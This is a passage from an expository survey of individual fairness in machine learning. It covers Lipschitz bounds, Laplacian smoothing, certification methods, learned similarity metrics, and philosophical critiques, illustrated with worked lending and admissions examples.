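Large differences count for more if the penalty raises them to a power higher than 2. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, studied the whole range of exponents. Write q for the exponent. In a large sample the penalty becomes the average of the slope to the power q, with the density again counted twice. On a single scale, the best slope is then proportional to the density raised to the power −2/(q − 1), so the density matters less as q grows. For the population with a sparse middle tenth, this gives:

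| Exponent | Slope in the crowded parts | Slope in the sparse tenth | Share of the rise in the sparse tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 3.4 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.6 | 16% |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Raising the exponent q also increases the penalty for narrow spikes. The penalty for a spike of radius ε is V(m) · ε^(m−q), which grows as the spike narrows if q is greater than m. El Alaoui and colleagues show that the best score can have spikes when q ≤ m and is continuous once q reaches m + 1. With ten features, an exponent of 11 or more is therefore enough to make the best score continuous.

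But continuity is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound. For q > m, their result limits the difference between two people's scores to a constant times the distance between them raised to the power 1 − m/q. With ten features (m = 10) and q = 11, this power is 1/11, so two people must be 2,048 times closer to halve the limit on the difference between their scores, compared with twice as close under a Lipschitz bound.

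As q goes to infinity, the penalty depends only on the steepest link, the one with the largest ratio of score difference to length. *Algorithms for Lipschitz Learning on Graphs* (Kyng, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2015) presents fast methods for this case. Given scores for some people, the methods choose the other scores to make the largest ratio as small as possible. Many solutions usually achieve this, so the methods then minimize the second-largest ratio, the third-largest and so on. This bounds the ratio on every link. For pairs without a link, the bound depends on the length of the path between them, as with any local bound.

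If all links have the same length, each person whose score is not given in advance gets the midpoint between their neighbours' highest and lowest scores. With exponent 2, they get the average of their neighbours' scores. For someone whose five neighbours score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5 and the average is 0.2. Using the midpoint instead of the average reduces the largest gap to a neighbour from 0.8 to 0.5, but increases the gap to the other four from 0.2 to 0.5.

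For n people and m links, minimizing the largest ratio takes expected time proportional to m + n log n, and the full sequence of minimizations takes up to n times as long. Kyng and colleagues tested the method on points in a four-dimensional cube by using a limited number of known values to recover the first coordinate. The method's error stayed steady as they added points without known values, while the error with exponent 2 grew.

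Ignoring density can also make predictions worse. El Alaoui and colleagues constructed a case with two dense groups on a line, separated by a sparse gap of width 2ε. The true answer is constant within each group and changes steeply across the gap. They proved that the error with exponent 2 stays below a limit that doesn't depend on ε. Their limit for the infinite exponent is larger by a factor proportional to (1/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 when ε = 0.001. Simulations followed the same pattern. Both methods were allowed slopes steep enough to match the true answer. A regulator who set L below 1/ε would have forbidden those slopes. El Alaoui and colleagues recommend q = m + 1, the smallest exponent that avoids spikes, because larger exponents make less use of the density.

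### The case for averages

An average prevents one odd pair from determining the whole model. For example, a logistic rule that scores applicants on a single qualification is steepest at its midpoint and has only one setting for steepness. Reducing the steepness to fix an excessive slope for one pair there makes the score less informative about everyone. An average weighs the harm to that pair against the harm of less informative scores for everyone else.

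Kyng and colleagues keep the worst-case bound but allow a few exceptions. Their method can discard a fixed number of the given scores, chosen to reduce the largest ratio as much as possible. In the earlier example with nine refused applicants at 0.45 and one approved applicant at 0.55, discarding the one approval cuts the largest ratio from 10 to 0. The approved applicant stays in the graph and gets a new score that fits those of the neighbours. Finding the best scores to discard takes polynomial time when the goal is to minimise the largest ratio, but the same problem is NP-hard with exponent 2.

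Averages are also easier to estimate than a global Lipschitz constant. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the largest score gap near each person, about 26,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of how many features describe each person. The number of people needed to estimate the global constant can grow exponentially with the number of features.

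An average can also agree with human judgement. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) averaged the slopes of a text classifier's outputs with respect to input features that carry information about gender. They asked annotators whether the classifier's predictions looked biased, and the average matched the annotators' answers better than an existing measure based on counterfactual changes to the text.

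They also proved that a Lipschitz bound of L keeps their average at or below L, but an average at or below L does not guarantee that bound. Their occupation classifier has 28 equally weighted outputs. If a gendered word moved probability from "surgeon" to "nurse" with a slope of 2.8 for each, and left the other 26 outputs unchanged, the average slope would be only 0.2.

### Certifying the worst case around each person

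Certification methods prove a limit on how much a model's output can change over a whole region around a person. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) does this for photographs, where comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether two people are similar. Its method, LASSI, uses a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers and back again without loss. Moving these numbers in one direction changes a single attribute, such as skin tone. LASSI treats every version of a person's photograph along a short line segment in that direction as a similar person.

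LASSI then trains a network to give all points on the segment nearly the same representation. In a step called centre smoothing, LASSI adds random noise to the input and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. This step gives the radius of a ball that contains the smoothed representations of the whole segment. Smoothing the final classifier with random noise gives a second radius, within which the decision cannot change. If the second radius is larger than the first, everyone on the segment gets the same decision, with a probability that the user can set close to 1.

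Peychev and colleagues report that LASSI increased certified individual fairness by up to 90%. Each certificate requires many noisy runs of both networks, and it covers only the variations that the generative model can produce. If the direction for skin tone also changes a person's apparent age, the certificate covers the combined change, not a change in skin tone alone.

In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratia and Weller certify scores computed from ordinary records. For each person, they bound the largest score gap within a distance δ by enclosing everyone within that distance in a box and calculating the range of possible values at each layer of the network. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. An earlier method based on integer programming could take 12 hours to train a network with 32 hidden units on a machine with several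 graphics processors. Wicker and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on a laptop in under an hour.

The certified gap is often larger than the true one. With m features and straight-line distance, the corners of the box are at a distance of √m × δ, so with 100 features the box includes people up to ten times δ away. The calculated ranges also become looser as networks grow.

Wicker and colleagues then average the certified gaps over people and find an upper limit on this average for any population within a transportation distance γ of the sample. They argue against a global certificate because it would also constrain implausible cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. The table shows their results for predicting whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 test records.

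| Training method | Accuracy | Average certified gap | Certified gap under population shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed from the data | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Penalty on the certified gap | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Penalty on a lower estimate under shifts | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Penalty on the upper limit under shifts | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The 0.999 in the first row means the certificate guarantees almost nothing, though it doesn't prove that the model was unfair, since it is only an upper limit. The strictest training cut the average to 0.002 but lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. Even then, an average of 0.002 over 1,000 people could include two people who each have a gap of 1. An auditor who wants to protect everyone would need the largest certified gap as well as the average.

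*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that repairs an existing network so that its decisions are provably consistent within a region around each person on a chosen list. Each region contains everyone who differs from that person only in sensitive attributes such as sex or age, and it can also allow small differences in other features. ProF first adjusts the network's earlier layers to shrink the range of values over each region. It then uses integer programming to change the last layer so that everyone in a region gets the same decision.

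The second step needs tighter limits than simple ranges provide. In a small example network from the paper, the lowest possible output is −0.6, but multiplying out the ranges gives −1.8, because this assumes two hidden units can both reach their maximum at once. ProF avoids some of this error by tracking how the units depend on the inputs. For people outside the chosen list, improvement was measured but not proven. On average, ProF removed 95.9% of the unfairness on the full datasets and 93.2% over the whole input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best earlier methods.

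*Correct-By-Construction* instead covers every possible input, but only compares people who are identical apart from sensitive attributes. Such people are at distance zero under a metric that ignores those attributes, so the guarantee doesn't limit how differently the network treats two people whose incomes differ by a dollar. Even this narrower property is rare in networks that weren't trained to have it. The paper cites an earlier check of 25 classifiers that found 19 unfair and was inconclusive for the other six.

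Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024), in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, derive a Lipschitz bound for graph neural networks from the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. Their full bound multiplies terms from every layer and can greatly overestimate the true constant, so in training they calculate the slopes for the whole network at each item in the data and add the largest combined slope to the loss. This adds little computation because standard software already calculates slopes during training. In tests on citation and co-author networks, they report achieving a better balance between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods did. They measured fairness by whether the items most similar to a given item in the data were also the most similar to it in the model's outputs.

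The training penalty doesn't certify a Lipschitz bound, because it measures slopes only at the data points and doesn't force them below a limit. For example, the lender's original cut-off has zero slope at all six loan applicants, since the only change happens at 0.5, where there is no applicant. A penalty on the largest slope at the data points would therefore be zero, although the jump at 0.5 means that no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all possible applicants. The calculation also accounts only for changes in an item's own features, so it leaves out the effect of changes in neighbouring items.

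### Stability under shifts

A limit on the score gap within one fixed distance is weaker than a Lipschitz bound. If scores may differ by up to 0.1 within a distance of 0.05, the scores of two people 0.001 apart can still differ by 0.1, which is 100 times the distance between them. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that such limits together give the full bound if they hold at every distance and shrink in proportion to the distance.

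They define a shift of size ρ as any rule that moves each person's record by a distance of at most ρ. A score is stable if no such shift changes anyone's score by more than Lρ. They prove that a score satisfies the Lipschitz bound with constant L if and only if it is stable for every ρ > 0.

The Lipschitz bound implies stability because a person's score changes by at most L times the distance moved, which is at most Lρ. Conversely, suppose stability holds, and let ρ = d(x, x') for two people x and x'. One permitted shift moves x to x' and leaves everyone else in place, so their scores differ by at most L · d(x, x'). If the distance is zero, the same shift is permitted for every ρ, however small, so the scores must be equal.

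The theorem is a worst-case statement because it tests each shift on one person at a time. A Lipschitz bound also limits changes in population averages. With L = 2, for example, a recession that lowers each applicant's qualification by up to 0.05 can change the average chance of approval by at most 0.1. But stable averages for one population do not imply the bound. Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 scores 0.5 except one person, who scores 0. The lender would give a 0 only to someone with exactly that person's record. If ten other people are within ρ of that person, a shift of size ρ can change the town's average score by at most 0.0005, but the same shift can change the score by 0.5 when tested on that person alone.

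Taturyan and colleagues treat group fairness as stability under a different kind of shift, one that changes the proportions of the groups but not any person's record. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls linearly from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from 0 to 1. The slope's magnitude, 0.4, is the gap that statistical parity measures. They built and tested a training method that uses these group shifts, and left methods for individual fairness to future work.

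## Whether a Lipschitz bound amounts to fairness

If smoothing achieves the Lipschitz bound exactly, nobody can point to a similar person who had a much better chance. But a classifier can satisfy the bound and still treat everyone, or everyone in one group, badly. The protection also depends on who chose the metric and how.

### Bad treatment that everyone shares

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. One counterexample is a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. Giving everyone the same score always satisfies the bound, yet applicants who would have done well can rightly complain. In another, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's risk score for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so the bound still holds,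 although every defendant looks more dangerous.

One reply is that the rejected applicants have suffered a mistake or an injustice rather than unfairness. Ben-David and colleagues' definition supports this reply. They define fairness as a comparison between people, so a classifier that decides about only one person can be wrong but not unfair. Fleisher answers that an influential theory equates justice with fairness, and that the applicants' complaint of unfairness sounds apt. Accepting the reply would also make the bound less useful, because it concedes that the bound permits clearly wrong decisions. Either way, a lender needs a separate reason to think its scores are justified.

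The bound can also forbid treatment that most people accept. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan (2018), who objected that a distance-based rule of treating like cases alike rules out sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bound can also work against people who want different things. If one of two similar job seekers prefers day shifts and the other prefers night shifts, the bound requires giving them nearly the same chance of each, which rules out simply giving both the shift they want.

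### Manipulating a score that satisfies the bound

Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows how to turn a fair score against one group. The method applies a second function φ to the scores. If φ never increases the difference between two scores, the new scores satisfy the old bound, because

|φ(s(x)) − φ(s(y))| ≤ |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5. Four applicants from group A all score just above the cut-off, while the scores of four applicants from group B are spread out.

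| Group | Original score | Shifted down by 0.11 | Folded between 0.50 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| A | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Under the original scores, everyone in group A and two members of group B get loans. After the shift, those two still get loans, but nobody in group A does.

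The last column uses what Räz calls a folding map. For a range from a to b, it leaves scores below a unchanged, replaces a score s inside the range with 2a − s, and lowers scores above b by 2(b − a). The map has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere and no jumps, so it cannot increase the difference between any two scores, but it reverses their order within the range. The lender now approves the weakest applicant in group A and refuses the three stronger ones. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly to prevent this kind of selection.

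Räz notes that these manipulations also affect other people. When one person's score is lowered, anyone with a higher original score must lose at least as much. If t is above s, φ(t) can exceed φ(s) by at most t − s, so the loss at t is at least the loss at s. The fold takes 0.20 from the strongest applicant in group A and from the two strong applicants in group B. They keep their loans only because the lender uses a cut-off. If it approved people at random with probability equal to their score, the manipulation would cut its best applicant's chance from 90% to 70%. With random decisions, the lender would therefore risk losing customers it wants. Random decisions protect less when the original score is flatter than the bound allows, because φ can then be steeper and lower only the middle range.

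Räz suggests that a fairness rule could also require scores to preserve the order of the people they rank. Ben-David and colleagues propose a related rule for yes-or-no decisions, that anyone whose features lie between those of approved people should also be approved. This rule makes sense when higher values of each feature make a good outcome more likely. If the original scores in the table measure qualification, the refused applicant at 0.52 lies between approved applicants at 0.50 and 0.75, so these three people are enough to show a violation. With d features, showing a violation never takes more than d + 2 people. Both rules would detect the fold but not the uniform shift.

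### Moral judgements inside the metric

Someone has to decide which differences between people may count, and Fleisher argues that this decision is already a judgement about fairness. Two hypothetical colleges have admissions systems that learn from their past decisions. The first system favours white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the college and in the job market holds black students back. The second college adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Its system may therefore treat a white applicant with 1400 points and a black applicant with 1250 as similar.

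Each system can satisfy the Lipschitz bound under a metric that takes race into account. To say that one use of race is acceptable and the other is not, we need a view about fairness that the bound doesn't supply. Fleisher concludes that the bound can't define fairness without circularity. Philosophers have long made the same criticism of Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike.

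The choice of metric can make the bound trivial. Räz points out that a firm could record enough detail, such as fingerprints or DNA, to tell every person apart and then set every distance to 1. Any scores would then satisfy the bound at L = 1. Binns raises the opposite concern, that a classifier treats everyone with the same recorded features alike and so never judges anyone as a unique individual. Recording more about each person addresses this concern but also gives the firm more differences it could use to justify unequal treatment.

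Fleisher also argues that for some decisions no accurate metric exists. Suppose Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget volunteers for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't choose. If the two had been equally good before, the extra 20 points would have made Claire the better choice. Fleisher derives a contradiction by measuring each applicant's distance from an ideal student. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that Bridget and Claire are equally far from the ideal both before and after the retake, yet Claire's higher score must bring her closer to it.

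The argument is weakest where it infers equal distance from indecision. A metric doesn't have to rank people, so it can put Bridget and Claire far apart while keeping Claire's two applications close together. But someone still has to decide how much charity work and science prizes add to the distance between two applicants, and the committee may have no number it can defend. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, which would avoid such numbers but restrict treatment less.

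Dwork and colleagues expected disagreement about the metric. They wanted it to be public and open to continual refinement, and to reflect society's best available approximation where nobody knows the true metric. Publishing the metric lets critics challenge specific values, so a lender whose metric puts residents of two districts 0.3 apart has to defend that number. Fleisher accepts that a metric could usefully combine moral judgements people have already made, and that a violation of the bound is evidence of unfairness. He objects to treating the bound as a definition of fairness or as the only check.

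### Learning a metric

Some decisions already rely on something close to a metric, such as credit scores for loans or combinations of grades and test results for colleges. Dwork and colleagues thought machine learning could help build other metrics, especially for comparing two people in the same group, but that comparisons between groups might need human judgement. They suggested first building a metric for the majority and then having experts match each member of the minority to a comparable member of the majority. They left open how many questions experts would have to answer to estimate every distance to within a given factor.

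Later methods learn the metric from human judgements. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2020) asks people which of two individuals is more like a third. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues use human feedback or groups of examples that someone has chosen or written to be similar. A learned metric can give little weight to features that often differ between people who count as similar. Petersen and colleagues learned their metric for biographies this way. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) draws on a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons.

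A model can also learn from complaints without anyone writing down a full metric. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) develops a framework in which auditors report unfair treatment as the model makes decisions. The framework treats collecting these reports and balancing accuracy against fairness as separate tasks.

All of these methods can pick up the prejudices of the people whose judgments they use. Averaging more judgments reduces random error, but Fleisher points out that it doesn't remove a bias the judges share. Suppose two applicants should be 0.1 apart, each judge makes a random error of about 0.2, and all the judges add 0.15 because one applicant has a foreign name. With 100 judges, the random error in the average shrinks to about 0.02, but the average distance stays near 0.25. At L = 2, a lender could give these applicants scores that differ by up to 0.5 instead of 0.2. Fleisher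 recommends also using group statistics, since they can reveal a bias that appears only across many decisions.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects to measuring similarity by the features an algorithm chooses as predictors of the outcome. That algorithm could itself be unfair. Checking it with the Lipschitz bound would require another metric, and so on without end. Checking it with some other standard raises the question of why that standard isn't good enough for the original classifier. Several equally accurate algorithms may also imply very different metrics.

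Dwork and colleagues had raised the possibility of letting people help choose the metric for their own case. Eva replies that someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that can't detect racial bias. The classifier would then pass as fair because of their optimism.

### Reading a metric off a model

It may be easier to judge a metric than to invent one. *Individual Fairness Revisited* therefore starts from an existing model and looks for its minimal metric, one that satisfies the bound with L = 1 and has no distances that could be smaller. If any metric is allowed, there is exactly one answer, which is

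d(x, x') = |s(x) − s(x')|.

A model's minimal metric assigns each pair of people the smallest distance that satisfies the Lipschitz bound. Larger distances would allow greater differences in output than the model produces. Every model, however discriminatory, is therefore individually fair under its own minimal metric. This metric is as complicated as the model, which makes it hard to inspect.

Yeom and Fredrikson therefore look for the minimal metric among simpler ones that give each feature a fixed weight. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, they prove that it is

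d(x, x') = Σᵢ |βᵢ| · |xᵢ − x'ᵢ|.

The difference between two people's scores can't exceed this sum, and it equals the sum when all the differences between them move the score in the same direction. Making any weight smaller would therefore break the bound.

Suppose a lender's score is 0.5 times payment record, plus 0.3 times income, plus 0.2 times a rating of the applicant's district, with each feature running from 0 to 1. If two people differ only in district, their scores can differ by up to 0.2. A regulator can ask whether an address should ever make that much difference. If the model also had a coefficient of zero for race, it would make no direct use of race, but the district rating could still act as a substitute.

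The lender shouldn't simply adopt the minimal metric as its fairness standard, because a metric taken from a biased model contains the same bias. It is useful only if someone independent decides whether the distances are acceptable.

### The gap between groups that the bound allows

Whether individual fairness also protects a group on average depends on how far the metric puts that group from others. Dwork and colleagues measured this with the transportation distance between whole groups, which they call the Earthmover distance. For two groups of equal size, it is the average distance between matched people when the matching makes that average as small as possible. If the sizes differ, the matching can split people into fractions.

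The theorem covers metrics that satisfy the triangle inequality and have no distance above 1. At L = 1, the largest gap the bound permits between two groups' average scores equals the transportation distance between the groups. For other values of L, we first multiply every distance by L and cap the results at 1.

One half of the proof is short. For any matching of the two groups, the gap between their average scores equals the average score difference within the matched pairs, and no pair's scores can differ by more than the distance between the two people. The gap therefore can't exceed the average distance in the matching where that average is smallest.

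The other half of the proof shows that some permitted score reaches this limit. Finding the score with the widest gap is a linear program. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, finds the matching with the smallest total distance. The duality step leaves out the rule that scores can't exceed 1. But if no distance exceeds 1, the scores span a range of at most 1, so we can shift them all into the allowed range without changing the gap. For the log-ratio version of the bound, Dwork and colleagues proved only the upper limit.

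Suppose one group has two members with qualifications of 0.45 and 0.80, and another has two with 0.55 and 0.90. Pairing the members in order of qualification gives an average distance of 0.1, so with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the groups' average scores can differ by at most 0.2. If the groups had the same qualifications, their average scores would have to be equal.

When the groups are far apart, the theorem offers little protection. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which the metric separates people with good credit from people with poor credit. Under their assumptions, a population of 1,000 would include 100 minority members, and the poor-credit cluster would contain 90 of them and 90 of the 900 others. A lender hostile to the minority can send everyone in that cluster an insulting advertisement, which drives away 90% of the minority but only 10% of everyone else. The lender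 still satisfies the bound because everyone in the cluster got the same advertisement.

### Smoothing inside a disadvantaged cluster

Smoothing can't correct this kind of discrimination if each person's neighbours all come from the same cluster. Suppose four applicants live in a northern district and four in a southern one. In each district, the applicants' payment records are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. The lender gives everyone in the north a score of 0.8 and everyone in the south 0.2. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their payment records, plus w if they live in different districts.

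With w = 1, everyone within 0.15 of an applicant lives in the same district and has the same score, so the residuals, the Laplacian penalty and the local constant are all zero. Neither repeated averaging nor a larger λ changes any score. The global constant is 0.6, so the scores also satisfy the full Lipschitz bound at L = 1.

The result changes if the metric gives the district less weight. The table uses a radius of 0.15 and equal weights for everyone in a neighbourhood, including the applicant.

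| | w = 1 | w = 0.1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation distance between districts | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest gap in average scores allowed at L = 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Global constant of the original scores | 0.6 | 6 | No finite value |
| Average size of the residuals | 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Gap in average scores after one round of averaging | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0 |

With w = 0.1, each southern applicant has two or three northern neighbours. One round of averaging raises southern scores to between 0.40 and 0.46, and the global constant falls to 2. With w = 0, all eight applicants are neighbours and all get a score of 0.5. The scores and the smoothing method are the same in every column, so whether smoothing detects and reduces the gap depends only on w.

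The methods of Zhao and Ng and of Petersen and colleagues discount sensitive directions in a similar way. But discounting the district isn't enough if other features correlate with it. If discrimination has lowered southern incomes, a metric that includes income can keep the two clusters apart. The lender would then have to decide whether to discount income too, which is the same kind of judgement as the SAT adjustment.

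The lender also can't learn from averaging which district had the right scores. If all eight applicants were good risks, the fair correction would be to raise the southern scores to 0.8, but averaging lowers every northern score by 0.3 and raises every southern score by the same amount.

Dwork and colleagues propose another remedy, which they call fair affirmative action. It assigns each member of the disadvantaged group a probability distribution over members of the other group. These distributions are chosen to keep the average distance small and, together, to cover the other group almost evenly. The firm then chooses scores for the other group, considering its losses on both groups. Each disadvantaged person gets the score of someone drawn from their distribution. In the example, matching each southern applicant to the northern applicant with the same payment record would give both the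 same chance of a loan.

This makes the groups' average scores nearly equal and keeps the Lipschitz bound within each group. Between groups, the bound can fail. A disadvantaged person's largest violation is the most by which their score difference from anyone in the other group exceeds the bound. The average of these largest violations is at most the average distance in the matching. Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric so that the strongest members of the two groups count as similar, because unequal access to resources can leave people with undeveloped potential that the original metric doesn't measure.

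### Checking groups as well as pairs

Eva proposes a group standard, base rate tracking, that needs no metric between individuals. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome that the score predicts, such as repaying a loan. The standard requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. If northern and southern applicants repay equally often, the gap of 0.6 in their average scores violates this standard, whatever weight a metric gives to the district.

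Under this requirement, the gap in scores may be neither larger nor smaller than the gap in base rates. The upper limit resembles the Lipschitz bound. A lower limit for individuals would require dissimilar people to get dissimilar scores. The Lipschitz bound contains no such rule, so it permits rejecting everyone.

Average scores can hide what happens within a group, though. Suppose the original scores in the folding example are the applicants' true chances of repaying. The gap between groups A and B in average folded scores (about 0.03) is then no larger than the gap in their expected base rates (about 0.04), even though the lender now refuses the three best applicants in group A. Eva acknowledges this weakness and recommends adding other group standards, such as equal error rates.

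A base rate can also reflect past discrimination. If southern applicants default more often because employers underpay them, base rate tracking allows lower scores for them. Eva responds that such standards apply to the predictions, and that a lender can still give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment in its decisions.

Eva concludes that group standards work at least as well as the Lipschitz bound for detecting bias. But group standards don't give a rejected applicant a comparison to use in court. Ben-David and colleagues point out that adding or removing one person can change whether a dataset satisfies statistical parity, so no small set of people can prove that it has been violated, whereas two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz bound.

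However, the bound doesn't identify which member of the pair was wronged. Ben-David and colleagues want every proof of unfairness to name the mistreated person. This is easy for loans, because everyone prefers approval. They then measure unfairness for each person, for instance as the probability that comparing that person with a randomly chosen one would prove that the first was mistreated. They can compare two imperfect classifiers by averaging these probabilities.

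Other measures can rank classifiers differently. In the earlier example with nine refused applicants and one approved applicant, all similar to each other, nine of the ten can prove mistreatment. But if we count how many decisions would have to change, the classifier looks nearly fair, because refusing the tenth applicant would treat everyone equally, even though it would leave that applicant worse off and help nobody. Ben-David and colleagues also consider a stricter comparison, in which one classifier is better only if every proof of unfairness against it also counts against the other. This avoids choosing a measure, but it leaves many classifiers unranked.

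The individual measure can also show which group is harmed. With w = 0 and L = 2, comparing a southern applicant with one of the eight applicants chosen at random has a one-half chance of proving that the southern applicant was mistreated, while the same comparison never proves this for a northern applicant. With w = 1, no comparison proves that any applicant was mistreated.
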